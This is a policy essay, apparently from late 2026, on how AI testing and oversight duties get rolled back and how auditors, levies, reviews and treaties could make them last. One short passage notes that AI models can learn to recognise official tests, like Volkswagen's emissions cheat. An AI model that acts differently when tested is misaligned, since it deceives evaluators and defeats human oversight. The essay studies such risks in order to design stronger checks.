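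Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model might give a probability of one in five, for a perplexity of 5. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Perplexity has an advantage over the computing thresholds in American law. As developers become more efficient, they can build an equally capable model with less computing and stay under a fixed threshold, but the model's perplexity would still reflect its capability. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred perplexity to computing for roughly this reason, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure. Perplexity would also leave executives less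 room for judgment than Anthropic's requirement of a "strong argument" for safety.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he objected that a limit based on perplexity would miss much of what makes a model capable, because companies measure perplexity before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. He added that such a limit would be easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

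Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress such a limit would miss. Models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best downloadable models overall (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). If the most advanced models behaved similarly, two years of progress would take almost four years under a strict limit. Ivanov doubts they would behave similarly, because companies facing a limit would put more effort into everything it did not cover.

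A perplexity limit would slow progress, but it would start to drift as soon as companies adopted it. Its usefulness would also depend on who measured perplexity, because the result varies with the text. A company could make a model look weaker by choosing text that is harder to predict. An outside evaluator with a secret set of texts could prevent that, but the limit would still not cover anything the model learned afterwards.

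## Which AI evaluation obligations are most exposed to rollback

When regulators, legislators and companies weakened an oversight rule, they usually cut or postponed the testing and less often loosened the rules on who does it. The table compares each rule's first version with its current text, except for California, where it compares the vetoed SB 1047 with SB 53. Canada's guideline is missing because it hasn't taken effect.

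| Case | Who is covered | What is tested and how often | Who tests | Who can stop use | What follows from non-compliance | First element to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance, 2011–2026 | Weaker | Weaker | Somewhat weaker | Weaker | Mixed | Consequences |
| Britain's SS1/23, 2023–2026 | Same | Slightly stronger | Same | Same | Same | None since adoption |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, 2002–2026 | Weaker | Narrower | Largely the same | Same | Same in law | Scope |
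| EU AI Act, 2024–2026 | Weaker | Later | Slightly stronger | Slightly stronger | Mixed | Start date |
| US federal AI policy, 2023–2026 | Weaker | Mixed | Stronger | Slightly stronger | Weaker | The whole duty |
| California, 2024–2025 | Similar | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Outside audit |
| Colorado, 2024–2026 | Narrower | Weaker | No longer applies | Same | Same | Start date |
| Anthropic, 2023–2026 | Largely the same | Weaker | Stronger | Weaker | Slightly stronger | Frequency |
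| OpenAI, 2023–2026 | Stronger | Weaker | Largely the same | Slightly weaker | Same | Frequency |

Seven of the nine cases now involve less or later testing than first planned. Dates and intervals are easy to change because the test itself stays in the rules. Only the bank guidance and California's bill weakened their provisions on who does the testing. Federal AI policy and Anthropic's framework now provide for more outside scrutiny, but the outsiders still can't stop a release.

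The US bank agencies promised in 2018 not to punish banks for departing from guidance, more than seven years before they shortened the text of the model-risk guidance. With AI rules, legislators have more often delayed or dropped duties before they became compulsory. They postponed the EU's high-risk assessments and dropped Colorado's yearly assessments and the California and New York audits.

American health policy has a similar history. Scheffler (2024) calls several of the most consequential parts of the 2010 Affordable Care Act "ghosts" because Congress or the courts later repealed them or cut them back. Some had never taken effect, and others disappeared with little publicity. Scheffler attributes these losses partly to trade-offs between getting a law passed and making it last. A late start date can be one such trade-off, since it wins votes for a duty but gives opponents years to remove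 it.

### How far the bank analogy holds

The bank guidance lasted 15 years, while most AI duties are less than three years old. At the same age, the bank guidance was still getting stronger.

Four AI testing duties relied on an executive order or a company's promise, and all four ended or became looser within 16 months. They were the 2023 federal reporting duty and the original testing schedules of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Two others are in statutes, and neither has weakened so far. The EU's duties on advanced models have been in force for 16 months and California's SB 53 for 11.

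This suggests that legal form matters, but the evidence is thin. The four weaker duties lasted an average of about 13 months, or 53 months in total. If the two statutory duties were just as fragile, there would still be about a 13 percent chance that both would be intact today. One of the four changes, Anthropic's longer testing interval, was also arguably a correction.

The early losses may have occurred because AI rules often came before the practices they required. There were few outside evaluators, and the EU still lacked most of the technical standards its assessments were supposed to use. Large banks, by contrast, already had validation teams when regulators wrote the 2011 guidance, so much of it described work they were already doing.

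Other differences between banking and AI could speed up erosion. A handful of companies bear most of the cost of testing the most advanced models, so they can coordinate more easily than thousands of banks. They can also argue that slowing them down would help a foreign rival, which was President Trump's reason for postponing an AI order in May 2026. Bank lobbyists had no equally powerful argument against validating a car-loan model. AI tests also go out of date within months, whereas a bank can keep comparing forecast defaults with actual ones for decades.

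Public concern makes rollback less likely. Banking crises are rare enough for voters to forget them, but three AI companies disclosed incidents in 2026 alone. As AI systems become more capable, security agencies also have more reason to want early access to them. But so far these pressures have produced only voluntary arrangements at the federal level, which companies can leave when concern fades.

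The bank case is therefore a better guide to how AI oversight might weaken than to when. Validators' weak position inside their own companies and examiners' difficulty in proving harm before it happens both have close parallels in AI, but the 15-year lifespan of the bank rules probably does not.

### How long laws and agencies usually last

A duty with a 5 percent chance of rollback each year would have a 46 percent chance (0.95^15) of surviving 15 years. Its chance of surviving would be 74 percent if the annual risk were 2 percent, and 21 percent if it were 10 percent.

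We can't tell from the bank case which of these rates is right, because a rule that lasted exactly 15 years is reasonably consistent with any yearly risk from about 0.2 percent to 22 percent. A rule would have only a 2.5 percent chance of ending within 15 years at the lowest risk in that range, and only a 2.5 percent chance of lasting at least 15 years at the highest.

Research on larger groups narrows the range. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) followed 426 US federal agencies created from 1946 onward and found that 251 no longer existed by the end of 1997. The paper reports this as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The data cover 6,550 years of agency life, so about 3.8 percent of agencies ended each year. At that rate, an agency has a 56 percent chance of lasting 15 years.

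One of the agencies that closed was the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions from 1972 to 1995. But other agencies often took over the work of those that closed, so these figures probably overstate the loss of duties.

Lewis also found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. If the yearly risks were 2.5 and 5 percent, 68 percent of the statutory agencies would last 15 years, compared with 46 percent of the others. An agency's risk of ending was about 67 percent higher when the sitting president belonged to a different party from the president under whom it was created. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) found that federal programs were also more vulnerable when party control of Congress had changed since their creation.

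Even executive orders often last. Later presidents revoked only about a quarter of those issued between 1937 and early 2021. The repeal of the 2023 AI order on the new president's first day was therefore unusually quick.

Good performance may not protect an oversight body. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012 and found that ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted heavy media attention. Whether an agency met its targets made no clear difference. An AI testing body with an excellent record might therefore be at risk if the public associated it with the previous government. The US testing center survived a change of government, but with a new name and a narrower mission.

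The most optimistic evidence comes from state referendums. *How long do policy changes matter*, an economist's summary of his own research, covers more than 800 policies that US voters narrowly passed or rejected after 1900. A century later, just under 80 percent of those that passed were in place, compared with just under 40 percent of those that failed. For the policies that passed, that is equivalent to losing about 0.2 percent a year, which would leave 97 percent in place after 15 years. The study attributes this persistence to people mostly not thinking about a policy once the vote was over.

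That finding casts some doubt on the idea that public attention protects oversight. Attention may get a rule adopted and then keep it open to revision, as the British results also suggest. AI testing rules also lack the obscurity that protected many referendum policies, because a few companies think about them constantly. The rate for agencies is probably the better starting point, although it measures outright endings, whereas most changes to AI rules have been partial.

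How a law passes may also affect how long it stays unchanged. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan 2008) found that Congress amended laws sooner when diverse coalitions had written them than when strong, unified ones had. The EU's AI Act needed a very diverse coalition, and EU legislators amended it within two years. One party controlled California's government when SB 53 passed, which should make the state slower to amend it, but Congress could still preempt it.

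Companies also have less reason to invest in complying with a law they expect to change, according to a description of the pair's later project in Grantome, a database of research grants. One rollback can therefore make the next easier. If companies expect the EU to postpone its high-risk rules again, they will hire fewer assessors, and fewer people will defend the rules as the new date approaches.

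Some rollbacks are likely even if each duty is fairly durable. If seven independent duties each have a 5 percent chance of being rolled back in a given year, the chance that all seven survive five years is only 17 percent. A single repeal is therefore weak evidence that oversight in general is weakening.

### Seven duties ranked by exposure

The table scores seven kinds of evaluation obligation from 1 (well protected) to 5 (badly exposed). A high score means an obligation has a weak legal basis, costs that fall heavily on a few companies, few organized supporters, results that outsiders can't see, or wording that someone could soften unnoticed. The scores are the author's judgment, based on US and EU rules in force in December 2026.

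| Duty | Legal form | Concentration of cost | Organized supporters | Visibility of results | Quiet softening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent internal review | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 21 |
| Outside audit | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 19 |
| Power to halt release | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Pre-release testing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 17 |
| Incident reporting | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Published frameworks | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
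| Whistleblower protection | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

Independent internal review is the duty most exposed to rollback and the one that most resembles bank validation. It depends on company policies and the White House Accord. Outsiders rarely see the results, and the reviewers work for the executives whose plans they might upset. Its main protection is its low cost, because a company gains little from abolishing a small team it can overrule.

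Outside audits have a few more supporters, such as METR and the firms that sell assessments, but so far only voluntary texts call for them. A bipartisan House draft published in June 2026 would require them twice a year for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In exchange, it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the draft, although one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, is a Democrat. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

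Halting a release costs a company more than any other duty here, so companies have the strongest reason to fight it. The European Commission can halt the release of advanced models, while in the US only the developer can. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators wanted to let the federal government block unsafe models, in a draft that would also override state AI laws. Repealing such a power would at least make news, so it scores better than testing on the risk of quiet softening.

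Security agencies want AI models tested before release, and EU and California law require some of this testing. But a company can test less often or keep using tests that its models have outgrown, and few outsiders would notice.

The three least exposed duties require few resources and are mostly set by statute. SB 53 requires frameworks and incident reports, and protects employees who report catastrophic risks. But one act of Congress could override the state laws behind all three. Because each duty is scored separately, the scores understate this shared risk.

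The ranking of the duties depends on the weight given to each criterion. The next table shows each duty's rank with equal weights, with triple weight on the cost score, and with triple weight on quiet softening.

| Duty | Equal weights | Cost tripled | Quiet softening tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent internal review | 1 | 3 (tie) | 1 |
| Outside audit | 2 | 2 | 2 (tie) |
| Power to halt release | 3 | 1 | 4 |
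| Pre-release testing | 4 | 3 (tie) | 2 (tie) |
| Incident reporting | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Published frameworks | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Whistleblower protection | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If lobbying drives rollback, the power to halt a release is the most exposed. If rollback happens mainly through gradual, unnoticed change, internal review is the most exposed, followed by audits and testing. The order within the top four is fragile, since changing one score by one point could tie audits with halting power. The gap between those four duties and the other three is more reliable, because the same four stay at the top when any one of the five weights is tripled.

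The ranking mostly fits what has happened. California and New York removed audits but kept incident reports and published frameworks. New York's governor negotiated away a ban on dangerous releases, and Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to hold models back. These events are a weak check on the ranking because they also influenced its scores. Internal review is the exception, since the Accord has just added it at six companies, but the ranking implies that it will be easy to remove or ignore later.

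The obligations most exposed to rollback aren't necessarily the most important. Losing a small internal review team might do little harm at a company that already ignores it, while weaker testing would leave auditors, regulators and the company's own executives with less information.

### Dated forecasts

The EU's next deadline is the best test of whether it will keep delaying its AI rules. The European Parliament's press release on its June vote, *AI Act* (2026), presents the amendments as simplification that keeps the law's main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, agrees that little changed but objects to that, because she thinks the high-risk rules demand too much and the EU has only postponed them. Critics like her will probably ask for more cuts before those rules start in December 2027.

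They may also be able to point to missing standards again. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, while the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. A late decision is possible too. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council, which represents national governments, gave final approval to the last delay at the end of June. That was about five weeks before most high-risk duties were due to begin.

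The forecasts about statutes start from a yearly risk of about 4 percent, the rate for US agencies. The estimates are higher where a rule is new, has already changed once or faces an active campaign. All the probabilities are the author's judgment as of 5 December 2026.

| Forecast | Probability | Test for resolution | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 31 January 2027, all six Accord companies have hired an outside auditor | 60% | Public confirmation for each company, from the company or the government | Higher if several name auditors before the new year; lower if the government extends the deadline |
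| By 1 December 2027, the EU postpones its rules for high-risk uses again | 30% | An amending law in the EU's Official Journal | About 15% if the main standards appear by June 2027; about 65% if the Commission proposes a delay |
| By 31 December 2027, the EU narrows or delays its duties on advanced models | 10% | An amending law in the Official Journal | Higher if fines lead to a trade dispute with Washington; lower after another serious incident |
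| By 31 December 2027, Congress overrides state testing or reporting duties for AI developers | 20% | A signed federal statute | Higher if a bill passes either chamber; lower if its sponsors separate the override from federal safety duties |
| By 31 December 2027, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind loosens a testing interval, a risk threshold or a condition for holding back a model | 90% | A comparison of published versions of its framework | Lower if a law sets minimum contents for frameworks |
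| By 31 December 2027, a leading developer delays a release and credits an outside evaluator, auditor or government tester | 25% | A public statement by the developer | Higher if the Accord's minimum standards let auditors delay a release |
| By 31 December 2028, a federal bank regulator restores a fixed minimum interval for reviewing banks' riskiest models | 5% | New guidance or a regulation | About 20% if a large bank fails because of a model it had not validated |

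## How oversight commitments could be made more durable

A government can sincerely promise to enforce a testing rule and still break the promise later, without changing its goals or giving in to lobbyists. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with houses on a flood plain. The government doesn't want anyone to build there, so it says it won't pay for dams. Once the houses exist, though, protecting them is worth the cost. Builders expect this, so they build anyway, and the government pays for the dams.

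Testing rules can fail in the same way. Suppose a government bans the sale of untested AI hiring tools from 2028. Preparing for the tests would cost companies $50 million and prevent $200 million of harm. If companies aren't prepared by the deadline, enforcing the ban would cost $300 million by taking useful tools off the market. Waiving it would cost only the $200 million of harm, so even a government that cared only about the public would waive it. Companies that expect a waiver don't prepare, and the public suffers $200 million of harm that $50 million would have prevented. The EU was in a similar position when it postponed its rules for high-risk AI for lack of technical standards.

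In a simplified version of Kydland and Prescott's model, x is how much companies prepare, p is the policy the government later chooses, and S(x, p) is the public's welfare. A government that waits until x is settled chooses the p at which ∂S/∂p = 0. A government that could commit to a policy beforehand would also consider how the expected policy affects preparation, and would choose the p at which ∂S/∂p + (∂S/∂x)(dx/dp) = 0. The two policies match only if preparation doesn't affect welfare or doesn't respond to policy. The government in this model considers the whole future each time it decides, so short-sightedness doesn't cause the problem. Longer memories, which Barr's account of the regulatory cycle might seem to call for, would not solve it.

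Patents show that governments can sometimes keep promises they later have reason to break. Once an invention exists, the public would gain from free copying, yet governments rarely cancel patents, probably in part because patent holders can sue. Nobody owns a testing requirement the way someone owns a patent, so its designers have to give somebody the motive and the means to defend it.

The government in Kydland and Prescott's model keeps the same goals, but a newly elected one may have different goals. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argue in *The Political Economy of Law* that elected officials design procedures partly to shape the later decisions of agencies, courts and their own successors. For example, a law can make an agency publish its evidence before changing a rule. A successor can still change the rule, but only slowly and in public, so the rule's supporters have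 warning and may have grounds to sue.

### Statutes, comment periods and levies

Putting a duty in a statute makes it harder to repeal quickly, as the contrast between the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the US bank guidance suggests. But a bad statute is just as hard to fix quickly, and an ambitious bill may lose its audit clause before it passes, as happened in California and New York.

A law can also require public comment before an agency loosens a rule. In 1977 US regulators required airbags or automatic seat belts in future cars, and in 1981 the Reagan administration rescinded the requirement. Car insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not justified its decision, partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. The agency issued a new rule the next year. The insurers did not work for the carmakers and saved money when fewer people got hurt, so they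 could challenge the decision in a way that bank validators could not.

Comment periods help whoever is best organized. In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Steven Balla studied a reform of how US Medicare pays doctors and found that the agency responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to those the reform was meant to benefit. AI companies would probably submit the most detailed comments on any testing rule, so the right to sue may matter more than the right to comment. If only loosening a rule requires evidence, companies will also fight each new test harder because it will be difficult to remove.

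Funding an overseer through a levy protects it from an annual budget vote. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by ending its funding, and never repealed the law that created it. A levy on listed companies has kept the US audit overseer running, though the SEC still cut its budget. But a levy also makes an overseer depend on the companies that pay it. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, supplied 12 to 15 percent of the revenue of its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision. If six AI companies shared a levy equally, each would supply about 17 percent. The law should therefore set the levy and prevent companies from choosing their overseer.

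### Who assigns and pays the auditor

The best experimental evidence on these designs comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, plants likely to cause heavy pollution had to hire auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of a firm that filed false reports. Yet auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), when a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000.

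*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

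Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported readings within the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to do this. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the improvement held within those firms, so it did not come from choosing more honest auditors. The plants then cut their pollution by 28 percent, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, a research network that some of the economists belong to. The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

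Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so nobody knows how much random assignment achieved by itself. They expected each part to be weak alone. For example, if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements, even a randomly assigned auditor would be tempted to invent them. The new audits cost almost twice as much as the old ones.

The regulator approved the reform in 2012 but didn't introduce it until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the study. Software now assigns the auditors, so officials can't choose them either. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since written random assignment into national rules. But the same rules mention audits that a project's own developer assigns, and they leave fees to later guidelines. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and poor transparency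 could undermine the auditors. A government can evidently adopt random assignment without securing the other parts of the reform.

For AI, a public body could assign each company's auditor at random, pay the auditor from a levy, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. Gujarat's experiment began with 42 audit firms, but there might be only three or four AI evaluators to choose from. The audits would also need to be backed by penalties, which the White House Accord lacks. Gujarat's plants probably reduced their pollution because accurate reports went to a regulator that punished serious violations.

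### Publication, protected validators and insurance

Publishing test results lets outsiders notice when testing stops or gets worse. Since 2017 the Indian state of Maharashtra has published star ratings of how much large plants pollute. J-PAL reports that in early results, a public rating made a plant more likely to receive a legally actionable notice from the regulator. Publicity seems to have put pressure on the regulator as well as the plants, so it could help keep rules enforced. But publishing some AI test results would help attackers, and companies may prefer tests that make their models look good.

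A law can also protect the people who do a company's internal testing. Under EU privacy law, companies can't dismiss or penalize their data protection officers for doing their job, and the officers report directly to top management. Germany goes further and requires a serious reason for any dismissal. The EU's highest court accepted that rule in 2022, in the case of an officer who had lost her job in a restructuring. A similar rule for AI validators would make incompetent ones harder to remove. It would also improve only their incentives and would not by itself give them the power to stop a release.

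Liability gives a company a reason to test even when no regulator is watching, and compulsory insurance gives its insurer a reason to check that it does. US nuclear operators have had to carry accident insurance since 1957. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. In exchange for the insurance requirement, Congress capped the industry's total liability, which leaves victims or taxpayers to bear the largest losses. The cap also helps explain why the system has lasted, because operators wanted it and so had a reason to support renewal. An AI law could similarly limit the liability of companies that pass an assigned audit. However, insurers can already exclude generative AI from standard policies, so compulsory cover might be very expensive at first.

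### Rules that tighten and reviews that recur

To prevent drift, a law can tighten its requirements as technology advances. Japan's Top Runner program does this with efficiency standards for cars and appliances. Regulators base each new target on the most efficient product on sale, and all manufacturers must reach it by a set year. Refrigerators became about 55 percent more efficient between 1998 and 2004, compared with the 30 percent or so that officials had expected. But some of that gain appeared only in the laboratory, and Japan had to rewrite the test in 2006 because refrigerators used much more electricity in homes than the test had indicated. An AI rule could require a harder test whenever the best model passes 90 percent of the current one, but someone would still have to check that the new test measured a real danger.

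Scheduled reviews are safer than expiry dates because the old rule stays in force if nobody acts. The US ban on assault weapons had a ten-year limit and lapsed in 2004 when Congress didn't renew it. The Clean Air Act requires regulators to review air quality standards every five years. They are often late, but they tightened the annual limit on fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic meter in 1997 to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. Suppose Congress has only a 30 percent chance of passing any law on AI testing in a given period. An expiring rule then has at most a 30 percent chance of surviving, while one that is only reviewed has at least a 70 percent chance. But reviews give opponents regular chances to weaken a rule, and in 2025 a new administration asked a court to throw out the 2024 particle limit.

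### Agreements across countries

Companies often argue against testing by saying that foreign rivals will skip it. An international agreement would weaken that argument. On 9 November 2026, six governments and ten AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The companies promised to disclose known risks and to install ways of shutting down the models they control, including during training. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could satisfy that clause without changing what it does.

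The declaration was still changing after its launch. The version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, has three more governments, including Britain and Japan, and one fewer company. It also lists verification as an urgent priority, which the Canadian version did not. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the US, China, Google and Meta were not among the first signatories. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

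allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that French president Emmanuel Macron told a UN summit on 23 November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had now signed the declaration, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. That requirement would give the declaration more force. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 similarly restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every UN member eventually joined, and use of the chemicals fell by about 99 percent. Members can also vote to speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical without negotiating a new treaty. AI is a harder case because a country that shut out American or Chinese models would lose the most capable systems, whereas manufacturers found substitutes for most of the chemicals.

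At the same summit, in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave countries a year to develop a framework for managing AI risks that includes independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wants it to include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to pursue the plan.

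Divisions within the AI industry may help oversight commitments last. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. Companies that want to slow down have a reason to defend an agreement that also binds their rivals.

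### The case for flexibility

Durability is harmful if the rule is bad. In 1975 the SEC began using credit ratings to decide how much capital brokers had to hold, and other regulators came to rely on ratings too. Issuers paid the agencies to rate their securities, and before 2008 the agencies gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later failed. Congress did not tell regulators to remove ratings from their rules until 2010, 35 years after the SEC began using them and after they had done the most damage.

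Fixed rules also favor large companies. A $5 million audit costs 0.05 percent of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue and 10 percent for one with $50 million. The larger company may come to support the audit because it keeps smaller rivals out. Organized support makes rules last, but it isn't evidence that they work, as the long life of Britain's Bubble Act suggests.

A fixed test is also easier to cheat. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize the official emissions test, and some of them emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. AI models can learn to recognize tests without anyone programming them to. People who vote for looser rules also have a fair complaint if an earlier government has made loosening almost impossible.

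Most of these objections apply more strongly to locking in specific tests than to locking in who tests and who can object. Kydland and Prescott's argument doesn't require an unchanging test, because a government can commit in advance to how its policy will respond to new events. US drug law already separates the duty to meet quality standards from the methods of testing. Since 1906 it has relied on the standards in the *United States Pharmacopeia*, and a private organization revises the tests. In 2008 officials linked a contaminant in the blood thinner heparin to dozens of deaths. Contaminated batches had passed the existing tests, but the organization introduced better ones within months, without waiting for Congress.

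An AI statute could likewise fix the auditor's independence, pay and right to object, and leave the choice of tests to a technical body. It should set conditions for auditors without naming particular firms, because naming them could entrench them, as the old rules entrenched the rating agencies. The technical body could still make the duty meaningless by choosing easy tests. To make that harder, the law could require the body to publish current models' scores on a test before retiring it, and to answer auditors' objections. Few people would object to dropping a test on which every new model scored 49 out of 50.

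### One audit duty written three ways

Suppose a country wants outside audits of its most advanced AI models and considers three texts:

1. **Guidance:** Developers should have an outside auditor assess their most advanced models every year.
2. **Detailed statute:** Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations must hire an accredited auditor every year to run the 50 tests listed in the law.
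3. **Statute on roles:** Software assigns an auditor to the developer of any model that scores above a set level on a capability test. A levy pays the auditor, who publishes a summary and can delay a release for 30 days. A technical body revises the tests every six months.

| Event | Guidance | Detailed statute | Statute on roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile administration | Withdraws the text in a day | Can't repeal it alone, but stops checking compliance | Can't repeal it alone; audits continue, but it appoints weak members to the technical body |
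| Lobbying campaign | Persuades the agency to add "where appropriate" | Persuades legislators to raise the threshold to 10^27 | Attacks the levy and the power to delay releases |
| Systems of many small models | Developers decide whether the text applies | Each model falls below the threshold, so none needs an audit | The technical body adds a test for the combined system |

The detailed statute is better protected than the guidance against a hostile administration but more vulnerable to new technology. If the length of task that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, and the legislature took three years to update its list of tests, that length would double ten times before the tests changed. Under the statute on roles, it would double fewer than two times between revisions.

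The statute on roles has a different weakness, because a president who can't repeal it can leave the seats on its technical body empty, and then nobody updates the tests. From January 2017 to March 2022, the US board that hears federal employees' appeals had too few members to decide cases, and almost 3,800 piled up. The law could guard against this by letting auditors add their own tests whenever the body misses a revision. Assignment by software also helps because it continues until somebody decides to stop it.

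The third text would also be the hardest to pass, since companies have the most to lose from the power to delay releases. If legislators had to compromise, they could drop that power and keep the assigned auditors, the levy and the repeated tests. Gujarat's auditors could not close plants, but they reported to a regulator that could, and the plants cut their pollution. An AI law without the 30-day delay would likewise need to send the audits to an agency able to punish companies for what the audits reveal.
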